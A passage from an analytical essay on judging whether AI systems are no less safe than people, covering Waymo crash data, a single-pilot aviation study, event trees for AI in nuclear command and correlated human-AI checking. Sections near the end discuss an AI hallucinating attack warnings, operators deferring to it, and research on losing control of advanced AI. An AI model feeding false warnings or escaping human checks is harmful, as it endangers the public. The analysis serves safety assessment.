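| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
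| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's totals don't separate crashes in which its car hit another vehicle from those in which another vehicle hit its car, so they don't show whether unexpected braking is part of the reason. The reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are large enough to ease the worry that robotaxis protect their passengers by putting other people at risk.

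*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This method needs no mileage data, so it covers every company that reports crashes. It cannot show that any company's cars crash less, but its results fit the large reductions at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, describes its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 relevant crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

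The injury figure almost matches Waymo's own, which makes it unlikely that the company's result depends on how it handled the data. But in San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. These figures could both be right, because the two studies cover different periods and IIHS includes minor crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

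### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in each county. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. The mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

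Crash rates also depend on whether an assessor counts crashes or the vehicles involved in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles driven. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. An assessor who compared Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make its cars look up to twice as bad.

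Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. US government researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, and Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for them. That estimate is uncertain and may not hold in every city. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

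The human benchmark has a large effect on comparisons between cities. Waymo's cars have fairly similar injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

Waymo mainly compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, rather than with the careful and competent drivers of UK law. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If their injury crash rate were half the average driver's, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower than theirs. Limiting the comparison to newer cars changes the result only slightly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims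 over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

### What critics say about the record

*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), a Bloomberg article, collects the doubts of several independent researchers. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a post on the same mailing list as Ladkin's, lists similar doubts.

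Software updates are the hardest problem. Koopman thinks every update could invalidate earlier experience, and he told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major ones. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and the robotics researcher Missy Cummings suggested that a faulty update might be the cause. Waymo replied that it tests every major update on the road and in simulation. It also points out that safety researchers routinely combine data on many versions of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking.

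Waymo had earlier published the same comparison for the 170.7 million miles to December 2025. As a rough check, subtracting those figures from the newest ones leaves about 100 million miles, nearly all from the first half of 2026, with 61 injury crashes against a human benchmark of 358. This is a reduction of 83%, so any changes Waymo made in those months did not noticeably worsen the average.

At nearly 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would need about a month without a serious injury to show that a single software update was no worse than human drivers in that respect. It would need more than a year without a death to show the same for deaths. If Waymo updates its software more often than that, its record is evidence of how well the company tests new versions, and only indirectly of how safe the current version is.

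Changes in where the cars drive raise a similar difficulty. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the human benchmark makes the comparison fairer, but the result then doesn't apply to freeways. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the result may not apply to snowy roads either.

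Koopman also noted that Waymo drives about half of its California miles without passengers, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. This answers the objection well for crashes in general, but empty seats could still explain part of the drop in injuries.

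The cars' record also depends on remote staff, who advise cars that get stuck. Cummings objects that outsiders don't know how much these staff do. A comparison of whole processes should include them, but the good results then reflect the cars and staff together, and might not last if each employee had to look after many more cars.

Koopman suspects that companies will pick a flattering baseline, for instance by counting only crashes that were mostly their own fault. Waymo's main figures aren't limited to those crashes. Liu complained that he had not seen the raw data, but Waymo publishes its mileage, a list of its crashes and the benchmark figures, and IIHS used the mileage in a separate study. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company, because no other company published its driverless miles.

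### What the record shows about deaths

Nobody can yet show from crash records that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, and Waymo says so. It reports deaths together with serious injuries because its cars have driven too few miles to test the two separately.

Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles, and Waymo had not directly caused either one. The Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that simple division gives a worse death rate than the US average of about one per 80 million miles. Two crashes are too few to show that Waymo's rate is worse, since the 95% interval runs from about 15% of the US average to four and a half times it. The US average also includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

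With two fatal crashes, the bound is 6.3/n, so Waymo would need about 580 million miles in total, without a third fatal crash, to show a rate below the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that RAND used. Koopman expects a clear comparison at around 2 billion miles. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's cars would reach that total in about eight and a half years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

### Less serious events as a substitute

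When deaths are too rare to compare, researchers can compare more frequent events, such as injuries, airbag deployments or insurance claims. This works if the ratio of deaths to these events is about the same with the AI as without it.

For Waymo, that assumption has some room for error. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so each of those crashes would have to be more than five times as likely to kill someone before the cars caused more deaths per mile. So far, serious injuries have fallen further than injuries in general, which suggests that Waymo's injury crashes are less deadly than human drivers'. Its cars are therefore unlikely to be more deadly than average drivers on these streets.

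But an AI can have rare accidents of a kind that human drivers don't. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi from Waymo's former competitor Cruise. The robotaxi then drove another 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian trapped beneath it. Most human drivers would probably have stopped. A count of minor crashes would not have predicted this accident, and it can't show how likely it is that one fault will affect every car on the same day.

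### Simulated accidents

Simulation lets engineers repeat dangerous situations as often as they like. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

The simulation includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it estimates how many of those the AI would prevent. It leaves out d, the new hazardous events that the AI would add, because records of past crashes don't contain them. Engineers can invent new situations to test, but they may not think of the right ones. The simulator also has to be more reliable than the claim it supports. If it misrepresents one dangerous situation in 100, a perfect score cannot show that the AI fails in fewer than one in 1,000.

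### Counting what engineers already believe

A clean record seems more convincing when there were already good reasons to expect one, such as careful design and thorough testing. Bayesian methods combine a starting belief based on those reasons with the record, but somebody can get almost any answer by choosing a convenient starting belief. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this by using only one or two statements from experts about the failure rate, and then assuming the least favourable starting belief that fits them.

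Suppose experts are 90% sure that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate, p. In the least favourable case, they are 90% sure that it is exactly a tenth, and the remaining 10% falls on a rate just above p. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers is

0.9e^(−0.1pn) ÷ (0.9e^(−0.1pn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

This reaches 95% when n is about 0.83/p, or 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If the experts were only 50% sure at the start, the car would need about 300 million miles, so their opinion would not reduce the driving required.

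The saving therefore depends entirely on whether experts who are 90% sure are right 90% of the time. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to reliability researchers, Strigini (2025) warned that expensive analyses showing that accidents are improbable enough are often wrong. Even with the same 90% confidence, a limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours would still leave about 830 million hours to fly.

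In practice, developers use their clean record so far to justify more driving, which researchers call confidence bootstrapping. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites work by Peter Bishop and colleagues, who think this practice is inevitable and have used conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk as driving continues.

### Running the AI silently beside the old process

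The owner of the hypothetical plant could connect the AI controller to the gauges but not to the valves. For a year, the old controller would run the plant while the AI recorded what it would have done. The AI's mistakes would harm nobody, and both controllers would face the same conditions, including any that engineers had not thought to simulate.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study that was close to a silent trial. An AI read mammograms alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. The AI could still affect decisions, because a high score sent a case to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. But the researchers could see what each reader would have caught alone.

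This works well for mammograms because reading one does not change it, but a controller's actions change what happens next. If the AI would have opened a valve at ten o'clock and the old controller left it shut, the pressure recorded at five past ten reflects the old controller's choice, and the record does not show what the pressure would have been under the AI. Test cars with a safety driver have the same problem. When the driver takes over, engineers have to work out afterwards whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

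Silent running doesn't make emergencies more frequent, so if the plant had a real one every five years, collecting 6,000 to test an AI trip would take 30,000 years. Silent running also can't show whether operators would stop watching the gauges once the AI controlled the valves.

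## Tracing failure paths in cockpits and nuclear command

When accidents are too rare to count or too terrible to wait for, engineers list the events that could begin one and trace what else would have to go wrong before anyone got hurt. They then compare these failure paths with and without the proposed change.

At the hypothetical chemical plant, an AI controller could make the path to a burst vessel more likely by letting the pressure rise more often. It could weaken a safeguard if operators stopped testing the trip because the AI seemed reliable. It could also open a new path, such as a hacker changing the AI's settings. An assessor can find these changes before a vessel bursts, but only for paths that somebody has thought of.

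### One pilot awake instead of two

A recent European study used this method to assess whether letting one pilot fly an airliner alone for part of the cruise, while the other sleeps, could be as safe as keeping two at the controls for the whole flight. Manufacturers have proposed the change so that long flights would need fewer pilots. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in other aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the study from a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

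*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results. In an extended minimum-crew operation (eMCO), the cruise is the only phase with one pilot at the controls. A single-pilot operation (SiPO) has one pilot from take-off to landing.

The researchers first described how a two-pilot crew handles a long list of situations, including a fire, a fuel leak, an engine failure, a sick passenger and a bomb threat. They then asked what would be missing in each situation if one pilot were flying and the other were asleep. Their evidence came from published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in Airbus simulators. One examined sleepiness and boredom, and the other equipment failures and medical emergencies. In both experiments, the resting pilot was away from the cockpit for up to 150 minutes.

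The baseline already includes some time with only one pilot awake. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and gives the napping pilot 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. The proposal would therefore make an existing risk last longer, and the comparison has to measure how much risk the extra time adds.

### What the second pilot does

The most obvious hazard is that the only pilot awake falls ill. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight-hours. It also cites US records from 1980 to 1989, which include 51 cases on scheduled airline flights. The other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all of them. Another 32 cases, on charter and similar flights, led to 32 deaths, all of which investigators attributed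 to flying with a single pilot. The records may exaggerate this contrast because they were of accidents and could have missed charter pilots who fell ill but landed.

Aviation doctors use a short failure path to decide who is healthy enough to fly. Under their "1% rule", a pilot in a two-person crew may have at most a 1% chance a year of sudden incapacitation, which is about one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that about a tenth of a short flight is so close to the ground that losing a pilot is immediately dangerous, and that the other pilot then fails to take over one time in 100:

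1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per hour

If nobody else could fly the aircraft and no machine could land it, every pilot incapacitation would end in a crash, and the risk would be one in a million per hour. The second pilot reduces that risk by a factor of about 1,000, to about one in a billion per hour, which matches the limit that regulators set for catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems. Replacing the second pilot only during cruise is easier, because an autopilot can hold the aircraft steady until the other pilot, who is asleep outside the cockpit, gets back to it.

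Pilots are more often only partly incapacitated. About 4,200 pilots answered the survey's questions about this, and on average they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight-hours, which is tens of thousands of times the rate of medical incapacitation. The survey didn't define "subtle", so the answers probably range from drowsiness to serious illness, but partial incapacitation would still be the more frequent hazard even if the figure were much lower.

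In the simulator, about 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They also reported being bored throughout. In a two-pilot cockpit, a colleague can start a conversation or notice the other pilot's eyes closing.

People can think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the trial procedure required a pilot returning from sleep to stay out of decisions for a fixed time. Most participants found this hard to follow. They thought it especially unrealistic for a captain to wake up in an emergency and take no part in handling it.

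Pilots also correct each other's mistakes. In one simulated flight, a pilot dealing with a passenger's medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. They used FORDEC, a method in which crews go through the facts, options, risks and benefits before making a decision, carrying it out and checking it.

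Even toilet breaks create a failure path. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet visits on average, but a pilot flying alone for two and a half hours would have to stay strapped in. Rutten and colleagues say that a pilot who cannot wait must count as incapacitated, at a time when the other pilot may still be half asleep.

### Replacing the second pilot

Manufacturers and the researchers suggested ways to provide each of these kinds of help without a second pilot in the seat.

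| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notices illness or drowsiness | Cameras and eye trackers | No instrument detects every kind, and sunglasses or poor light may interfere |
| Notices illness or drowsiness | A cabin crew visit every 15 minutes | Visits may come too late or miss mild confusion, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew |
| Checks decisions | Automatic checks, and pilots checking their own work | Machines can check only some predictable tasks, and people miss their own mistakes |
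| Shares the work in an emergency | Diversion plans made before take-off, automatic emergency descent, step-by-step prompts | Nobody has yet shown that the workload stays low enough |
| Can take over at once | An autopilot that keeps the aircraft stable, and rules for the newly woken pilot | Pilots may not follow the rules in a real emergency |

The detection time that a monitoring system has to match is fairly modest. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice subtle incapacitation in a colleague, with an average of 90 seconds. But a colleague can notice sweating, odd behaviour or a change of skin colour, and can ask questions. Software that looks for illogical control inputs gets little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long periods.

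Manufacturers said their aircraft would have monitoring systems, but didn't explain how these would work or what they could detect. They also said nothing about the systems meant to support handovers between pilots. The researchers therefore could not estimate how effective any of these systems would be.

Some results favoured the proposal. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower in the sleepiness experiment, and planned handovers caused no particular problems. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. However, few pilots took part. The second pilot was also already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a fire wakes the second pilot.

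### What "not demonstrated" means

EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate, with current cockpits as the reference, that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. Its five main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks, toilet breaks and similar needs, and detecting when a pilot is incapacitated.

The study did not calculate an accident rate for either arrangement, so it did not show that one pilot is less safe. The proposal failed for lack of evidence, as a treatment can in a non-inferiority trial that is too small, and it might still turn out to be safe. The international pilots' federation welcomed the study as support for its safety concerns but added that this was "not a final verdict", in a statement that Aviationline reposted as *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

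The study examined current cockpits and the additions manufacturers were willing to describe, not a machine-learning copilot. Language models have improved much since June 2025, and a system that could question a pilot's choice of airport might fill part of the gap. Its developer would still have to show how often it misses a mistake and how often it leads a pilot to abandon a correct decision.

Comparing one hazard at a time can be stricter than comparing whole flights. For most situations on their list, the researchers asked what would make that situation as safe as before. The French GAMAB rule would allow trade-offs between situations. For example, a pilot who has slept during the cruise might land more safely, which could outweigh some extra danger earlier in the flight. The researchers noted the extra opportunities for rest but could not tell whether pilots would be less tired. Nobody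 can add up the gains and losses without figures for how often each path leads to an accident.

### What aviation regulators did next

EASA planned rules for flying with one pilot in the cruise at an "equivalent or higher level of safety". It later postponed its decision to the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*. By January 2025, before the study came out, its safety plan put new cockpit technology ahead of any reduction in crew, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists the rulemaking project as on hold. The project's title now refers to "smart cockpits" instead of smaller crews.

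The agency wants airlines to use the new technology with two pilots first, and will consider other arrangements only if this experience shows a safety benefit. This order is sensible because the second pilot can catch the technology's mistakes, and researchers can test whether a camera or the second pilot detects the other pilot's drowsiness sooner.

This can prove more about common hazards than rare ones. By the 3/n rule, showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 cases takes about 300 cases without a miss. At two cases per 1,000 hours, airlines would collect 300 cases of subtle incapacitation in 150,000 flight-hours. At 0.45 per 10 million hours, 300 medical incapacitations would take almost 7 billion flight-hours, so researchers would have to simulate them. Flights with two pilots also can't show how a pilot behaves alone.

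EASA has been writing rules for AI throughout aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that in November 2025 the agency proposed its first general standards, which cover AI that assists people or works with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and the agency plans to decide in 2027. In June 2026, EASA extended its guidance to advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

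Ryan also describes FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026. It helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, much like the procedure that corrected the wrong airport in the simulator. Its developer says the pilot still makes the decisions. Testing it in a cockpit with two pilots would be a reasonable way to measure whether software can do some of the cross-checking.

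In September 2026, the US aviation regulator ended an exemption that had allowed single-pilot flights in certain Cessna Citation jets for 40 years. The change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The regulator cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). No AI was involved, but the case shows that failure-path studies can underestimate risk if they assume pilots follow the rules. Suppose a safeguard works 99 times in 100 when pilots follow the rules and never works when they don't. If pilots ignore the rules on a fifth of flights, the safeguard fails on about 21% of all flights instead of 1%.

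### A ceiling for accidental nuclear launch

Nuclear command systems collect warnings of an attack, help leaders decide what to do and carry their orders to the forces. AI already has a small part in this work. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says that the US system has more than 200 components and that simpler forms of AI are in use in areas including early-warning sensors. AI tools to support decisions may come next.

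Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear-armed states agree that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. They also propose agreeing on a numerical limit, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. This combines a no-worse standard with an absolute limit. If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met the limit, the chance of an accidental launch somewhere would be a little under 1 in a million a year.

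The model for this approach is civil nuclear power. US regulators originally required duplicate safety features without estimating how likely each kind of accident was. In 1975, a government study traced sequences of failures through a reactor and estimated their probabilities, and regulators used this method much more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986, they had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of a reactor's operation.

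Saltini and Pan want the nuclear command rules to specify a result in the same way. They borrow the US nuclear regulator's example of a skydiving rule that requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't say whether a rip-cord or an automatic device should open it. Countries will use AI in different ways, and inspectors would struggle to verify rules about particular software. A rule that only requires a human in the loop also doesn't limit the risk, because a person who approves whatever appears on the screen would satisfy it.

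### Following a false alarm

An event tree starts with one event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Saltini and Pan sketch a tree that begins with an AI hallucinating data about a threat. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the AI produces ten false reports of an attack every year. Separate sensors expose most of them, operators check the rest against the original data, and commanders question any that remain. Each safeguard fails one time in 100.

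| Stage | False reports a year that get past it | The same, if operators defer to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports an attack | 10 | 10 |
| Separate sensors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Operators | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Commanders | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Yearly chance of an accidental launch | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last column, operators have come to trust the AI so much that they miss one in 10 false reports. This makes the risk ten times as high, even though a person is still in the loop. The Federation of American Scientists warns about this kind of deference, in which a person goes from making the decision to watching the AI make it.

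Both results are far above the proposed limit. Even with careful operators, the risk would have to fall by a factor of 100 to meet it. A fourth safeguard that also failed one time in 100 would bring the risk down to the limit of 1 in 10,000,000, but with no allowance for launches that start in some other way, such as a forged order. A full assessment would need a tree for every starting event and would have to add the results together.

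AI could also lower the risk. It can process more sensor data than people can, which might reduce the number of false alarms or give leaders more time to check them. But if operators are deferential, the AI would have to cut false alarms from ten a year to one just to match the risk with careful operators and ten false alarms. If it only halved them, the risk of a launch would be five times as high, even though anyone who counted only the alarms would see an improvement.

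### Safeguards that fail together

The calculation assumes that the three safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that some share c of the false reports has a common cause that defeats all three, for instance because hackers have corrupted data that the sensors, operators and commanders all rely on. The yearly risk is then

n × (c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

where n is the number of false reports a year and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances that each safeguard fails independently. With ten reports a year and careful operators, the results are:

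| Share of false reports with a common cause | Yearly chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |

If 1 in 10,000 false reports involves a common cause, a fourth safeguard that relies on the same data would hardly reduce the risk. Meeting the limit would require that share to be below 1 in 100 million. Nobody could show this by counting reports, so engineers would have to find the common causes and remove them.

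The single-pilot study gives the example of a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, after which people typically have 15 to 30 seconds to act usefully. The pilot at the controls can put on an oxygen mask at once, but the sleeping pilot has to wake up, understand what is happening and find a mask in that time. Multiplying the two pilots' separate chances of falling ill would give a tiny probability of losing both, but it would leave out the loss of pressure, which threatens both at once.

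A false alarm in 1983 shows the value of an independent check. The Soviet Union's partly automated warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. His reasoning did not depend on the faulty system. If an AI had combined every source into one assessment and chosen which data to show him, he might have checked its conclusion against evidence that contained the same mistake.

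Saltini and Pan therefore recommend that states keep several layers of protection that are very unlikely to fail at the same time, as civil nuclear regulators still do, rather than rely on probabilities alone.

### Numbers that outsiders cannot check

The most serious practical objection is that nobody outside a government can measure the baseline. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes nuclear command systems as opaque and very different from one country to another. In China the term "nuclear command system" refers mainly to software, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for everything from detecting an attack to directing the forces. There have also been too few nuclear crises to supply much data.

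The historical record cannot replace this information. About 80 years without a known accidental launch shows only that the risk is below roughly 1 in 27 a year, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000,000 a year would take 30 million years without a launch. Warning systems, weapons and political tensions have also changed so much that the 80 years can hardly be treated as repeated trials of the same process.

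An assessor can partly judge whether AI makes the process more dangerous without knowing the baseline risk. If AI changes only the operators' chance of missing a false report, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, then this path becomes ten times as likely to lead to failure, however often the sensors and commanders fail. Experiments with operators could measure that change. But the result holds only if the other safeguards stay the same and still fail independently, and it can't be used to determine whether the total risk is below the limit.

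Some branches may be impossible to measure. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that human behaviour, organisations and safety culture are hard to model with these techniques. In a crisis, a commander's scepticism may depend on the morning's news or on fear of being blamed for missing a real attack. An analyst who enters 1 in 100 for that branch is guessing, and the plausible range might run from 1 in 3 to 1 in 1,000.

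A limit on accidental launches also doesn't cover governments' need to be able to launch when they decide to. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the American "always/never" rule, under which the president must always be able to use nuclear weapons and nobody may ever use them without the president's authority. A state could make accidental launches much less likely by adding delays and approvals, but it might then fear losing its weapons before it could respond to a real attack. Su and colleagues report that fear of missing an attack could push states to adopt AI faster and more widely. An assessment that left out missed warnings would probably not persuade those states.

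The limit also leaves out deliberate launches. If AI helped one country track another's nuclear forces, the second might plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack, before its weapons could be destroyed. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, even if neither country had put AI into its own command system. Saltini and Pan's general goal is broad enough to cover decisions made under such pressure, but a tree of technical failures could easily omit them.

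Saltini and Pan accept that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They argue that trying is still worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control does not guarantee safety. They are at least partly right, since a government that can't estimate how often its operators believe a false report has learned that it doesn't know whether its main safeguard works.

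When an attempt to assess the risk fails, what happens next depends on who has the burden of proof. In aviation, manufacturers did not supply the details needed to show equal safety, and EASA kept the two-pilot rule. No regulator has similar power over a nuclear-armed state, whose government could install the AI even if its analysts reported that they couldn't estimate the risk. The proposal would be more useful if states also agreed to keep any AI component out of nuclear command until someone can show that it does not increase the risk.

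### Refusing direct control

Some researchers don't think this comparison should decide every case. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, studied how people might lose control of advanced AI. They generally recommend weighing where an organisation uses an AI, what tools the AI has and what it is permitted to do. But they would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

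One argument for such a ban is that the safety analysis could be wrong. Suppose analysts put the yearly chance of an accidental launch at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they missed something and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 100 times the proposed limit. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible mistake in the analysis, so making the AI more reliable would barely help.

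A ban on giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons could in principle exclude a system that is safer than the people it would replace. A similar ban on safer AI drivers would lead to deaths every year, because human drivers kill so many people. No country is known to have launched a nuclear weapon by accident, so there are no such yearly deaths for an AI to reduce, and nobody can currently show that it would lower the remaining risk. The case for refusing direct control is therefore strong, at least until both of those facts change.

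But a ban on direct control covers only the last step before a launch. Stix and colleagues themselves distinguish between an AI that transcribes military archives and one that helps select targets. An AI that reports an attack to the president controls no weapons but could start the sequence that leads to a launch. Saltini and Pan say that preventing AI from taking independent control does little to reduce the risk of unintended launches, and they doubt that excluding particular kinds of AI would keep the risk below a given level. Combining a ban on direct control with a path-by-path assessment of all other uses would cover more of the danger than either alone.

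### Commitments to human control

Governments have so far preferred promising human control to setting limits on the probability of failure. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint document on human control during a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022. In November 2024, the leaders of the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Not every nuclear-armed state has made an explicit commitment, and Saltini and Pan point out that there is no simple way to verify one.

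US policy has since become more specific. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, who then led the US nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

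The word "informing" could make this commitment broad, because it might cover the people who check warnings as well as those who carry out orders. Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that states broadly agreed on human control but had not clearly defined which actions it must cover. One government could take human control to mean that a person checks the raw sensor data, and another that a leader approves a recommendation prepared entirely by machines. The first promise adds a safeguard against false data to the event tree, but the second may not, because the leader may simply believe the data.

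Su and colleagues recommend that governments turn the principle into standards for testing and oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a common US framework for assessing AI in nuclear command, with tests as close as possible to real use. Operators would work with the AI while tired, distracted or under pressure, and other testers would attack the system to see how the software and the people responded. The results would let analysts replace an invented figure for how often operators believe a false report with a measured one.

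## People and AI checking each other

The usual argument for pairing a person with an AI is that each catches some dangers the other misses, so together they should miss fewer than either would alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies this argument to laboratories. A benchmark had rated language models unsafe for laboratory work because they scored below 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that the score describes an AI working alone, while a laboratory would use it beside a researcher. If the researcher notices 80% of hazards and the AI notices 70%, only 6% go unnoticed by both (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). Radpour wants tests to measure how much safer the team becomes when the AI joins it.

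That is the right comparison for a no-worse standard, but the 6% figure is correct only if the researcher and the AI make their mistakes independently. If the AI also misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the two together still miss 20%, the same as the researcher alone.

### Dangers that both miss

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the general formula. The paper studies software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a human reader.

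chance that both miss = m_H × m_A + cov

Here m_H and m_A are the average miss rates of the human and the AI. The last term is the covariance of their errors, which is positive when cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangers. If the covariance between their misses is zero, 1% of dangers get past both. If it is 0.03, 4% do. A covariance of 0.03 can arise even if the checkers don't influence each other, for example if a quarter of the dangers are hard to see and each checker independently misses 40% of those and none of the rest. Both then miss 16% of the hard dangers, which is 4% of all dangers. Adding the second checker therefore reduces misses by a factor of 2.5, compared with 10 if the covariance were zero.

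*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint misses by the rate expected if the misses were independent. This ratio is 4 in the example above. An assessor could estimate it by planting known dangers and counting how many get past both checkers.

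The covariance can also be negative. An AI with a poor average score could be very useful if it rarely missed the dangers that people find hard to spot.

### The price in false alarms

If either checker can raise the alarm, the two together will raise more false alarms than either would alone. If each raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases, independently of the other, 9.75% of safe cases will have a false alarm (1 − 0.95²). Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms.

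| Rule | Dangers missed, covariance 0 | Dangers missed, covariance 0.03 | False alarms in safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Either can raise the alarm | 1% | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 16% | 0.25% |

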